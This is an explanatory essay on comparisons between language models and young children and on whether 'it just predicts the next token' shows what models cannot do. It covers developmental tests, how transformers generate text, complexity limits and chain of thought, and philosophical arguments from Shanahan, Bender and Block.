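# Comparing language models with young children, and what "just predicting the next token" leaves out

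## What is being claimed when a language model is compared with a child?

Language models are computer programs that produce text, and today's chatbots run on them. Since about 2022, engineers, journalists and psychologists have often compared these models with children. Some people say a model is as clever as a child of a certain age. Others say a three-year-old still outperforms it, or that the comparison is meaningless because the model "just" predicts words.

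The best-known comparison came from Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who spent months talking to LaMDA, the company's language model for dialogue. He told the Washington Post that if he hadn't known it was a program, he would have thought it was "a 7-year-old, 8-year-old kid that happens to know physics". Tiku (2022) reported the remark in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, along with Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was sentient. The comparison with a child describes how LaMDA came across in conversation, and doesn't depend on whether it was sentient.

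Two years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, matched three OpenAI models with stages of schooling in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He described GPT-2 (2019), which could write a few plausible sentences and barely count to five, as roughly a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) as an elementary schooler and GPT-4 (2023) as a smart high schooler. He called the analogy "highly imperfect" and based it on what would have been impressive from a child of each age.

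Models are also said to do worse than children. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote in *BabyVision* that the best models of the time consistently failed on basic visual tasks that even 3-year-olds "can solve effortlessly". News coverage described the children as even younger, as in The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*.

The Lemoine affair also provides an example of a "just" claim. The full headline of NYU Tandon's *Google engineer believed chatbot had become an 8-year-old child* adds that, according to experts, LaMDA is "just programmed to sound 'real'". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the Post that we now have machines that "mindlessly generate words". That dispute was about sentience, but people use the same wording to reject claims about ability, and whether it proves anything about ability is a separate question.

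### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Words are not always split where a reader would split them. For example, the Pythia models split "Nine" into "N" and "ine" (Shah and Varma, 2025, *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models as cognitive science theories*). Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens of thousands, will come next. The probabilities below for the token after "The dog buried its" are invented, but a real model returns a list of this form.

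| Next token | Probability *p* | Surprisal, −log₂ *p* |
|---|---|---|
| bone | 0.50 | 1 |
| toy | 0.125 | 3 |
| head | 0.0625 | 4 |
| piano | about 0.001 | about 10 |
| all other tokens together | about 0.31 | |

The program picks one token, often at random with these probabilities as weights, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A page of prose takes several hundred rounds. Because of the random choice, the same question can get different answers. In *Comparing Machines and Children*, Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) gave LaMDA classic experiments used with children. They therefore ran every task ten times and averaged the results.

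The probabilities come from training. A model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers (the version of LaMDA that Kosoy and colleagues used had 137 billion). In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the network receives passages that people have written and has to predict each token from those before it. It incurs the penalty shown in the right-hand column of the table, which is 1 if the passage continues with "bone" and 10 if it continues with "piano". After each batch of text, an automatic procedure shifts all the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Nobody writes in rules of grammar or facts about dogs. Anything the network encodes about either is there because encoding it lowered the penalty. Aschenbrenner reports that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion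 tokens.

A model fresh from pretraining continues documents. Given a question, it may well answer, but it may also produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Post-training turns it into a model that answers. Developers first train it further on examples of instructions properly carried out. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people (or other models) rate its answers, and developers adjust the network to make highly rated kinds of answer more probable. LaMDA had gone through some tuning but not this second step. Kosoy and colleagues counted that as an advantage for their purposes, because feedback from raters might remove the mistakes that would have revealed a failure on a developmental test. Many recent models also write out their working before they give a final answer, and they produce it token by token, like everything else.

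LaMDA took only text as input when Kosoy and colleagues tested it. A vision-language model also takes images. Its software typically converts a picture into a series of numerical codes, which the network processes together with the tokens of the question. All the models that Chen and colleagues tested were vision-language models, so Lemoine's comparison and theirs concern different sorts of system as well as different sorts of task. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use "LLM" for both kinds of model, as many writers do, so readers often have to look up which kind a claim is about.

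### How psychologists test young children

The children in these comparisons range from infants to about 8 years old, and up to 12 in some studies. Kosoy and colleagues borrowed experiments designed for children aged 5 months to 6 years. *KidVis* (2026) compares 20 vision-language models with children aged 6 and 7. Chen and colleagues tested groups aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the studies, uses answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada.

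Babies cannot answer questions and four-year-olds cannot read a page of instructions, so developmental psychologists have spent decades developing other ways to test what children can do. Kosoy and colleagues remark that nobody could judge a child's abilities accurately from conversation alone, though people often judge language models that way. Lemoine did so openly, saying "I talk to them. And I hear what they have to say". Frank (2023), in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, recommends the psychologists' methods to people who study models.

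Researchers usually measure where infants look and for how long, because babies tend to look longer at something they did not expect. In Karen Wynn's 1992 study, five-month-olds watched objects go behind a screen, which was then removed to show either the right number of objects or a wrong one. Researchers take longer looking at the wrong number as evidence that the baby had kept track. In other experiments, infants watch a puppet try to reach a goal while a second puppet helps it and a third gets in its way. The experimenter then records whether the infant chooses the helper or the puppet that got in the way.

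Older toddlers can show what they understand by acting. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello had an adult drop things, sometimes by accident and sometimes on purpose, and watched whether the child would hand them back. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel built a machine for three- and four-year-olds that plays music when certain objects touch it. They called those objects "blickets", a made-up word, and the child has to work out which objects are blickets. Because the word and the machine are new, the child can't get the answer from anything they have heard before.

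Once children are about three, psychologists can also tell them a short story with pictures or dolls and ask about it. In one famous story, a character moves another's toy while the owner is away, and the child has to say where the owner thinks the toy is. Psychologists also ask control questions, such as where the toy really is. A child who gets that wrong hasn't followed the story, so her answer about the owner's belief can't show whether she understands beliefs.

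School-age children can take something closer to an ordinary test, as long as it is short and has little or no reading. In the vocabulary task that Tan and colleagues use, the child gets a word and picks one of four pictures. Guessing yields 25% on average, so only scores above that suggest the child knows the words. Wrong choices are also informative, because a child who confuses two related things will pick a different picture from one who is guessing. The program selects each child's next item by estimated difficulty, since a long run of items that are too hard would upset a five-year-old and a long run that are too easy would bore a twelve-year-old.

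Children who saw different items cannot be compared by counting right answers. The scoring therefore rests on a statistical model which, in its simplest form, puts the probability that a child of ability θ solves an item of difficulty δ at

P = e^(θ−δ) / (1 + e^(θ−δ)).

When a child's ability equals an item's difficulty, the child has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Ability one unit above the difficulty raises that chance to about 73%, and ability two units below lowers it to about 12%. The versions in use also add a floor for lucky guesses. The researchers estimate a child's ability, θ, from which items the child got right, so they can place children on one scale even if the children had few items in common.

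Vision-language models can take the picture tasks almost unchanged, but researchers have to rewrite the experiments for a text-only model. To test LaMDA, Kosoy and colleagues described the puppet shows in words and turned looking-time measures into questions about preference. They kept the control questions and gave LaMDA a score of zero whenever it failed one.

### Four claims under one sentence

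Someone who says that a language model is like a six-year-old may mean that the two get equal scores on some test, have equal ability, use the same internal process, or learned in the same way. People conflate these claims in public debate, often even within their own remarks.

The most modest claim is that a model and a child score equally on a test, and it is the only one that a test result can establish directly. Aschenbrenner makes a claim about scores when he writes that GPT-4 beats the vast majority of high schoolers on exams such as the SAT. Tan and colleagues found that children did relatively better than the models on addition and relatively worse on fractions, so a child and a model could get the same total on a mathematics test with very different sets of right answers.

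A claim of equal ability goes beyond test scores to whatever the test was supposed to measure. Chen and colleagues make a negative claim of this kind when they conclude from low scores that current models "still lack fundamental visual primitives", meaning the basic visual skills on which others build. That inference depends on a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system can do under good conditions, and performance, which is what it does on a given test under that test's constraints. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a girl who fails a test about other people's beliefs because the wording of the question confuses her, and they add that a model can likewise have trouble with the required reply format.

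A comparison can also be about process, the steps that lead from question to answer. Chen and colleagues hold that people find the missing piece of a pattern by matching shapes directly, whereas models convert the shapes into something like a verbal description and reason from that, losing detail on the way. Test scores are only indirect evidence of process. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish them from findings about what information a network encodes, and from experiments that alter that information to see whether the answer changes.

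Part of Bender's objection in the Post was that humans learn their first language by connecting with caregivers, while models get large amounts of text and predict what comes next. Shah and Varma describe research on the narrower question of whether models improve during training in the same order as children do. A model could match that order even if it learned from quite different material.

One result from LaMDA shows that some of the four claims can be true without the others. Kosoy and colleagues gave it the story of the helper and the hinderer in words and asked which character it would rather engage with. It chose the helper in every run. Its average score was 5.0 out of 5, which their rubric defines as completely correct and as "equal proficiency to a child", and they list the task under the age of eighteen months. If we accept the infant finding as published, the claim of equal scores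 is true for this task.

This does not show that LaMDA and children have equal ability. To see one character as helping another, a child has to understand what the other is trying to do. Kosoy and colleagues tested that understanding separately, with an actor who keeps reaching for one of two objects and then finds their positions switched. LaMDA averaged 1.98 on this task, which infants manage before their first birthday. It also sometimes offered help to a person who had dropped something on purpose, while children distinguished this from an accident. Unless LaMDA did poorly because the tasks were rewritten as text, it lacked much of the understanding that the infant's choice is supposed to reveal.

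The researchers did not examine how LaMDA processed its input, but the two tasks began with different input. The infants had to work out who was doing what to whom by watching moving puppets, while LaMDA received sentences in which the experimenters had already described this.

LaMDA and a child of eighteen months clearly learn in different ways, since the child has read nothing and LaMDA's training text, by Tiku's account, ran to trillions of words. Kosoy and colleagues suggest that language itself may encode and pass on a preference for helpers, among other things. If so, LaMDA could have learned the preference from text, which an infant could not do.

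## Does "it just predicts the next token" show what a model cannot do?

People who say that a language model just predicts the next token are usually arguing that it cannot do something, such as add or reason. Their full argument about addition has three lines.

1. A language model predicts the next token.
2. If a system predicts the next token, no higher-level description of it, such as "it adds numbers", is also true.
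3. So a language model does not add numbers.

Language models do predict the next token, but that alone doesn't show what they cannot do, because one system can fit several descriptions at once. A pocket calculator switches transistors on and off, and it also adds. The argument needs another premise, that a system that predicts tokens cannot also have the ability in question. People rarely state that premise and instead imply it with the word "just".

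The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner named this kind of argument the "Redescription Fallacy" in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). They compare it to arguing that a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. They think the fallacy comes from treating questions about neural networks as purely theoretical, when evidence about what the networks can do should settle them.

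Sometimes the hidden premise is true. A doll that plays a recording of "two and two is four" when a child pulls a cord can't add, and "it just plays a recording" is a fair way to say so. We know the doll can't add because it produces the same sentence whatever anyone asks it. A "just" claim about a language model needs a comparable fact, so we have to ask how much we can learn about a model from the phrase "next-token predictor".

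### What "next-token predictor" describes

It tells us very little, for a mathematical reason. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text with tokens x₁ to x_T is

p(x₁…x_T) = ∏ p(x_t | x_<t),

where x_<t stands for all the tokens before x_t, and ∏ means that we multiply the factors for every position t from 1 to T. Suppose that a text begins with "The" with probability 0.1, that "dog" follows "The" with probability 0.02, and that "barked" follows "The dog" with probability 0.05. Then a text begins "The dog barked" with probability 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0001.

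The chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, p(b | a) = p(a, b) / p(a). When we multiply the factors, everything cancels except the probability of the whole text. The rule therefore holds for every probability distribution over texts, whatever its source. One such distribution consists of all the answers a good mathematician might write to a question, each with the probability that she would write it. It too splits into next-token predictions, and a machine that reproduced them exactly would write proofs as good as hers. A program that gives every token the same probability is also a next-token predictor, but it writes gibberish.

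The formal definition of step-by-step generation is equally permissive. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from a function f that takes a text and returns one token. The program adds that token to the text and applies f to the result:

f⁰(x) = x, fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

where the dot means joining the new token to the end. This procedure puts no restriction on what f computes. "Next-token predictor" names the form in which the output appears, and the work that produces each token could be almost anything.

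Addition gives a simple example of what that work might be. Suppose a passage in the training text reads "347 + 586 =" followed by the right answer, and the model's vocabulary has a single token for "933". The model's training penalty is the surprisal of that token. The table gives the penalty for predictors that work out more and more of the sum and then assign equal probability to each answer still possible.

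| What the predictor works out | Answers still possible | Surprisal of "933" |
|---|---|---|
| The answer has three digits | 900 | 9.8 |
| It also ends in 3, because 7 + 6 = 13 | 90 | 6.5 |
| Rounded to tens, the sum is 350 + 590, so the answer lies between 930 and 948 | 19 | 4.2 |
| It lies between 930 and 948 and ends in 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The whole sum | 1 | 0 |

Every bit of arithmetic the model does lowers the penalty, but only computing the complete sum brings it to zero. Two shortcuts together bring it close to zero, which is a reason to be careful about inferring correct addition from mostly correct answers.

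If the model writes one digit per token, it has to produce the 9 first. The hundreds digits add up to only 8, so the model has to account for the 1 carried from the tens digits, 4 + 8, before it writes anything. In 347 + 556, the tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer also depends on the units. A child who adds on paper from right to left doesn't have this problem.

A model might also have memorised the answer. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a large body of text could contain many of those sums. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, which is more than five million for each of the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3. A model that reliably predicts the answers to ten-digit sums must therefore be using a method that works on sums that were not in its training text. We have to test a particular model to find out whether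 it does this. Sums make up a tiny part of most training text, so training may well produce only shortcuts. But a model that gets a sum wrong has also predicted the next token badly, so "it predicts the next token" and "it adds" can both be true of the same model.

### A limit that does follow from the design

Some facts about how models work do limit what they can do. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the input tokens in parallel, but the layers run in sequence because each needs the results of the one before. The network goes through the stack once to choose each token, so the number of successive steps it can take per token is the same however hard the question is.

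This matters for problems in which every step depends on the last. Imagine a ball under one of five cups and a long written list of swaps. You can find where the ball ends up by following the list and remembering only its current position. Computer scientists call this a finite-state machine with five states. Merrill and Sabharwal report earlier proofs that a transformer which answers immediately cannot simulate every such machine. It can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of components that grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

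The result assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than the class containing the five-cup problem, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. It applies to a mathematical model of a transformer with limited numerical precision. It implies that for each fixed transformer there is some input length beyond which it can't get every case right, but not that a particular model will fail on ten swaps, or even a hundred.

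Writing out intermediate steps relaxes the limit. If the model writes the ball's position after each swap, those tokens become part of its input, and it can find the next position from just the last position and the next swap. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how long a chain a transformer needs for an input of n tokens.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can then solve | Example |
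|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Cannot follow five cups through arbitrarily many swaps |
| About log n | Little more, if anything | Still cannot always tell whether a route exists through a map of one-way streets |
| In proportion to n | Anything a finite-state machine can do | Five cups, any number of swaps |
| In proportion to n² | More again | The one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a time that is some power of n | Solving systems of linear equations |

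The positive results in the table are about slightly idealised transformers. They show that suitable network settings exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. In experiments reported in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), written steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as combining a series of rearrangements, the general form of the cup game, and shallow transformers gained the most. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) surveys the known results and reports that essentially all of them still place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰, while a transformer with unlimited steps can carry out any computation that a computer can.

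Researchers have also studied a way around the limit without extra text, in which a network runs the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares this approach with written steps.

The transformer that answers at once and the one that writes out its steps are both next-token predictors. Under the usual conjecture, only the second can follow the cups through a list of any length, so calling them next-token predictors doesn't tell us which one will fail. The limit comes from the fixed number of layers, and the second transformer gets around it by predicting more tokens.

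### Why stop at tokens?

A language model can also be described at a lower level than tokens, as a program that only multiplies and adds numbers. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why nobody insists that models are therefore just number-crunchers and have nothing to do with words.

Their answer is that it is correct to call the network a token predictor, and not just a number-cruncher, because developers adjust its numbers so that it gets better at predicting tokens. But in post-training, developers adjust the network again so that it answers questions, gives advice or writes medical reports to people's satisfaction. By the same reasoning, this makes it more than a token predictor.

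They illustrate this with two household products. Play-Doh was first sold as a wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy after children began to play with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. WD-40 was made to drive water out of machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the three philosophers found no good evidence that the company had changed the basic formula for that purpose, so they conclude it is still "just a water displacer". Language models have a history like Play-Doh's, because developers changed them to suit their new use.

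This is a good reply to someone who asks what a language model is for, but it is less useful for deciding what a model can do. The philosophers agree that WD-40 lubricates well. If WD-40 can be just a water displacer and still loosen a hinge, then being just a next-token predictor doesn't rule out adding or reasoning, whatever happened in post-training.

They also argue that token prediction doesn't explain why a model has some abilities and lacks others. If developers train one system to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice, both systems predict tokens. So that fact can't explain why the baseball system can name pitchers from the 1970s but can't describe how to whisk an egg.

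Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare the "just" claim with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams set out in 1966 and Richard Dawkins popularized. On that view, natural selection acts only on genes. But some genes spread by getting extra copies of themselves into the genome, even though this can disrupt how the genome works. To explain what happens, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber argue, a biologist has to consider both selection among genes and the opposing selection among whole genomes. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, the units that get copied, from interactors, the units that succeed or fail in their environment. Similarly, a language model assembles a paragraph by predicting tokens, but the relations that make the paragraph an answer to a question also need explaining.

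The three report general agreement that the gene's-eye view is no longer sufficient. Its defenders would disagree, but the three don't need that claim for their argument. They need only show that a true account of how something gets put together can leave out what another account supplies, and the baseball and baking systems are enough to establish that.

### Training objectives and what they produce

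Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that the "just" claim mixes up levels of optimisation. In his account, one process of improvement can create another, which then creates something else.

For humans, the outermost process is evolution, which favoured genomes whose carriers survived and reproduced. A genome can't contain the words of someone's native language or their mother's face, because these differ between cultures and individuals. Alexander adds that much of what could in theory be inborn, such as how to walk, isn't worth the space in the genome. So evolution produced brains that learn, and learning shaped the connections between neurons that we think with. For language models, the companies take the place of evolution. They chose next-token prediction as the learning method, which shaped the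 network's internal workings.

Alexander mainly argues that a process can optimise for something without that thing appearing in what it creates. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction, even indirectly. Similarly, training a model to predict tokens doesn't mean that it solves the sum by considering which tokens tend to occur near each other. He supports this with a study from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that found Claude uses an elaborate geometric calculation to place line breaks.

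Alexander concedes that the comparison with reproduction is slightly off, because it compares the outer process in humans with the inner one in models. He says the proper counterpart is predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. In an example he calls an oversimplification, a child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". He concludes that at any level where a model is a next-token predictor, a person is one too.

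That conclusion depends on the theory being right. Alexander takes his definition from Wikipedia, which describes predictive coding as a theory that "postulates" such predictions, and he writes that neuroscience increasingly treats it as a key principle of the brain. The theory is influential, but neuroscientists still disagree about how much of the brain's learning it explains. Even if it were entirely right, the match would be imperfect, because a language model outputs its predictions, while a brain would use them internally to perceive and learn, and would output speech and movement.

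The comparison with evolution doesn't depend on predictive coding, and it is enough to show that we can't infer what a model is unable to do from its training objective. It can't show that a model has an ability, though, because evolution also optimised jellyfish for reproduction and they can't do arithmetic. Alexander also asserts that the processes inside a model look like "good, normal thinking". He would need evidence about models to support that, and one study of line breaks provides only a little.

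### "You are just neurons firing"

The most common reply to the "just" claim is that if a model just predicts tokens, then you are just neurons firing.

The reply applies the same argument to the brain, which consists of cells that send electrical signals to one another. If a true low-level description always excluded higher-level ones, nobody could think or add, and people plainly do both. So it doesn't follow from "it predicts tokens" that a model can't add.

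This leaves open what models can do. A lava lamp can also be described as just molecules in motion, and it doesn't think. We know that people can add because we have seen them do it, including with sums that were new to them, not because we looked at their neurons. Evidence about models has to come from similar observations, or from finding out how they reach their answers. Someone who argues from "you are just neurons" to "so the model thinks too" makes much the same mistake as the original argument, treating a low-level description as if it settled what happens at a higher level.

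The reply doesn't answer every critic either. A critic can accept that firing neurons add up to thought and still deny that token prediction does, on the grounds that brains have something language models lack. But the critic then has to say what that is and show that the ability in question depends on it, as the best sceptical work on language models does.

### What the sceptics argue

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber quote Murray Shanahan as a proponent of the "just" claim. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) considers the objection that a model which solves new reasoning problems must be doing more than "just" next-token prediction. He replies that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". In his next sentence, which is less often quoted, he says it is noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model hasn't seen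 before, even if unreliably.

So Shanahan accepts that models predict the next token, but he doesn't conclude from this that they lack particular abilities. He also rejects the idea that models paste together pieces of their training text. In one of his examples, the prompt follows "brink, brank" with "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" with "spluffy", and then gives "crick, crack". The most likely continuation is "cruck", which a model produces by completing the pattern.

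Shanahan's doubts are mainly about belief and knowledge. When we give a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", he says, we are really asking which words are likely to come next, given how people write. The same goes for "Twinkle twinkle" and for a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. To a reader, the first is about a real event, the second is part of a rhyme and the third is about a fictional event. Shanahan argues that such differences don't exist for the bare model, the trained network by itself, because it has no way to check words against anything else. He accepts that the network contains knowledge, but in the way an encyclopedia does, without believing it.

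Shanahan thinks language models lack contact with the world. He finds it harder to decide whether they reason, because logic doesn't depend on subject matter. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and nobody needs to see a squirgle to work that out. But he questions whether we can trust their reasoning. We can rely on a theorem-proving program because each of its steps follows a rule of logic, and we would have to find out whether anything similar happens inside a language model.

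The three philosophers think post-training turns a token predictor into something more, while Shanahan thinks the result is still a model of how people write, "slightly skewed" towards what raters approve of. By the chain rule, any model that writes text has some distribution over next tokens, so the part of Shanahan's description about distributions holds however the model is trained. But whether "slightly" is accurate depends on the training. The more developers reward a model for correct or useful answers, the less its distribution reflects how people usually write. A description that was accurate for a lightly tuned model from 2022 may not fit one that has had a great deal of reinforcement learning.

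Readers took Shanahan's article as support for the "just" claim so often that he wrote a clarification, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). In it, he denies believing that a chatbot is just a next-token predictor and therefore can't have beliefs. He regrets writing that many tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now write "cast as". When he says that models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" doesn't always suit what lies behind a model's statements, even where it would suit what lies behind a person's.

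In the clarification, Shanahan also explains when the word becomes more appropriate. He imagines asking a simple chatbot whether the pot over there is full of water. A person would go and look, but the chatbot can't. He sees less need for caution with systems that take images, retrieve web pages or run programs, and less still with a robot that can walk over to the pot. His objection therefore applies more strongly to a text-only chatbot than to the systems that companies have since built around language models.

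*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) takes a firmer sceptical position. It claims that a model "just models a distribution of token sequences" and concludes that models can't truly replicate human intelligence without lived experience, giving physical common sense, social common sense and mathematical reasoning as examples. The argument depends on the premise about lived experience, which is more plausible for some of these examples than for others. It is reasonable to suspect that someone who has never handled a cup knows less about cups, but it is much harder to see why adding ten-digit numbers should require a body.

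The phrase "stochastic parrot" was originally a claim about meaning, though people often use it as a synonym for "next-token predictor". It comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper mainly about the risks of very large models. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". They argue that people who talk to each other model each other's beliefs and intentions, while a language model's training data contains only the form of language. In their view, when a reader finds a model's text coherent, the reader has supplied the coherence.

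Grzankowski, Downes and Forber point out that neither claim implies the other. Real parrots imitate sounds without predicting anything, and a system that predicts words might in principle be sensitive to what they mean. The two claims also need different evidence. Nobody disputes that models predict tokens, but several parts of the parrot claim are open to dispute. Shanahan's made-up words count against "stitching together", if that means reusing sequences the model has observed. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) casts doubt on models' claims to be conscious, but still describes current models as "surely more than 'stochastic parrots'".

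Bender and Gebru also make an empirical argument. They cite studies in which researchers altered test items to remove accidental clues, and they take the results to show that models had passed language tests without understanding language. Such evidence is relevant to what models can do, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects that failures on altered tests prove that a model lacks an ability only if abilities are all or nothing.

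### When an explanation counts against an ability

The "just" claim and the parrot claim are both attempts to explain away what a model appears to do. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions such an explanation has to meet. Two of the paper's four authors work at Google, which develops language models. The paper is about minds in general, but its conditions apply equally well to abilities such as reasoning.

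Some of these arguments are meant to show that a mental explanation is unnecessary. The critic says that a model's training explains why it gave the right answer, so we don't need to suppose that it reasoned. According to the four authors, this works only if the critic's explanation meets two conditions. The first, Competition, is that accepting it requires us to reject the mental explanation. The second, Better Explanation, is that it is the better of the two.

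Most "just" claims fail on Competition, because "it multiplied matrices" and "it worked out the sum" can both be true, as can a neurological and a psychological account of why someone reached for a glass. A critic who insists that the two compete must either accept that neurological explanations rule out human minds too, or explain why the cases differ. Appeals to training also fail to show what a model cannot do, because predicting the next token over a large body of text involves many different tasks. Completing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logical one. A model that learned to complete such sentences may or may not have learned to do so by reasoning.

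Critics usually defend Better Explanation by appealing to simplicity, since their account doesn't require a mind. But simplicity only decides between explanations that are otherwise equally good, and "it was trained to predict tokens" has the serious weakness of fitting whatever the model does. Suppose a model correctly says where the owner of a moved toy will look for it. If it can represent other people's beliefs, it should also succeed on different stories that involve beliefs. If it has only matched the story to familiar ones, it should fail when the details change. Both hypotheses are compatible with token prediction, which by itself predicts neither outcome. Critics should therefore argue for shallow matching directly, without appealing to the training objective.

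The four authors concede one case to the critics, which is when models report conscious experience. The training text contains a vast number of such reports by people, and these are plausibly a complete explanation of why a model would write one. Here the two explanations do compete, because the model would write the same words whether or not it had any experience.

An appeal to training text is therefore a serious objection when the text could have supplied the answer ready-made. The training text can't contain most of the answers to ten-digit sums, so a model that gets them right has to compute something. LaMDA's choice of the helpful character in the puppet story is closer to the reports of experience, because LaMDA could have picked up a preference for helpers from written language.

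Other arguments try to rule out a mental explanation altogether, on the grounds that a model lacks something the ability requires. Bender and her co-authors argue this way when they claim that a language model's text can't rest on any model of the reader's state of mind. The 2025 paper raises two difficulties for this claim. First, it is hard to know that a network has no representation of its readers, especially when post-training rewards it for predicting what they will like. Second, it is often unclear what an ability requires. For example, cognitive scientists still disagree about whether consciousness needs a body, so nobody can assume that it does.

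Grzankowski and Keeling's group call the prospects for such arguments bleak. That seems too pessimistic for arguments about abilities, because it is sometimes clear what an ability requires. To report whether a pot is full, a system needs information about the pot, and a chatbot that receives only text has none unless someone tells it. Following five cups through a list of any length takes more successive steps as the list grows, if the complexity theorists' conjecture is right, but a transformer that must answer at once can perform only a fixed number. In both cases the critic can say what the system lacks and why the task needs it, and a developer can remove the limit, by adding a camera in the first case and by letting the model write out its steps in the second.

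## When does it matter how a system reaches its answers?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that can hold a sensible conversation about anything but, in his view, has "the intelligence of a toaster".

The machine takes the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner for a fixed time, say an hour, and tries to tell whether the partner is a person. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagines programmers who list every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by writing whatever his Aunt Bertha would have said. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds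 the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour ends.

If the machine makes a good pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun for that exact conversation. Block concludes that the only intelligence the machine exhibits is its programmers'. He compares it with Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by using a trick he read about in a comic book. Jones moves second on one board and first on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board, so the grandmasters are playing each other.

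### What the lookup machine proves

Block argues against people who defined intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The lookup machine is designed to have that capacity. If it isn't intelligent, the definition is wrong, and whether something is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its replies.

This rules out at least one way of producing replies, but it doesn't require everyone to produce them as humans do. Block imagines Martians who write for our journals and whose films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that the Martians weren't intelligent after all.

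One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block cites an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He supposes, arbitrarily by his own account, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred. The list then has (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. That is a good reply when the question is what "intelligent" means, because one possible counterexample refutes a definition.

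Block's lookup table doesn't help someone decide whether a real system's good answers are evidence of ability. If a system responds sensibly to whatever a skilled judge types for an hour, it can't be looking up the whole conversation, because there are too many possible conversations to store. Llama 3 can't have memorised the answers to most ten-digit sums for the same reason. Block does suggest that a smaller machine, with fewer stored conversations and some tricks, might do as well as most people would. This is closer to the realistic worry about language models, that they store a lot of familiar material and use shortcuts for the rest.

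McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues against accepting Block's argument, which he says convinces almost everyone who hears it. Suppose scientists write a program that models a human mind. Programmers can sometimes speed up a program by working out its results in advance and storing them. An automatic procedure could do this to the entire mind program, turning it into Block's table without anyone having thought up any of the replies. McDermott holds that we should grant the table whatever mental states we would have granted the original program.

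I would say only part of this follows.

He shows that the table need not contain clever replies that someone wrote in advance. Even so, a printed book of logarithms doesn't calculate, although real calculation produced it. The two philosophies agree that the table can converse for an hour and no longer.

Block's table covers every possible conversation, so knowing how it works wouldn't change what anyone expects it to say during the hour. But nobody can test a real system on everything, and understanding how it works can help us predict what it will do in untested cases. Once we know how Jones plays, for example, we can predict that he will do badly against a single opponent, which his results against two would not have suggested.

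### How researchers trace a model's computation

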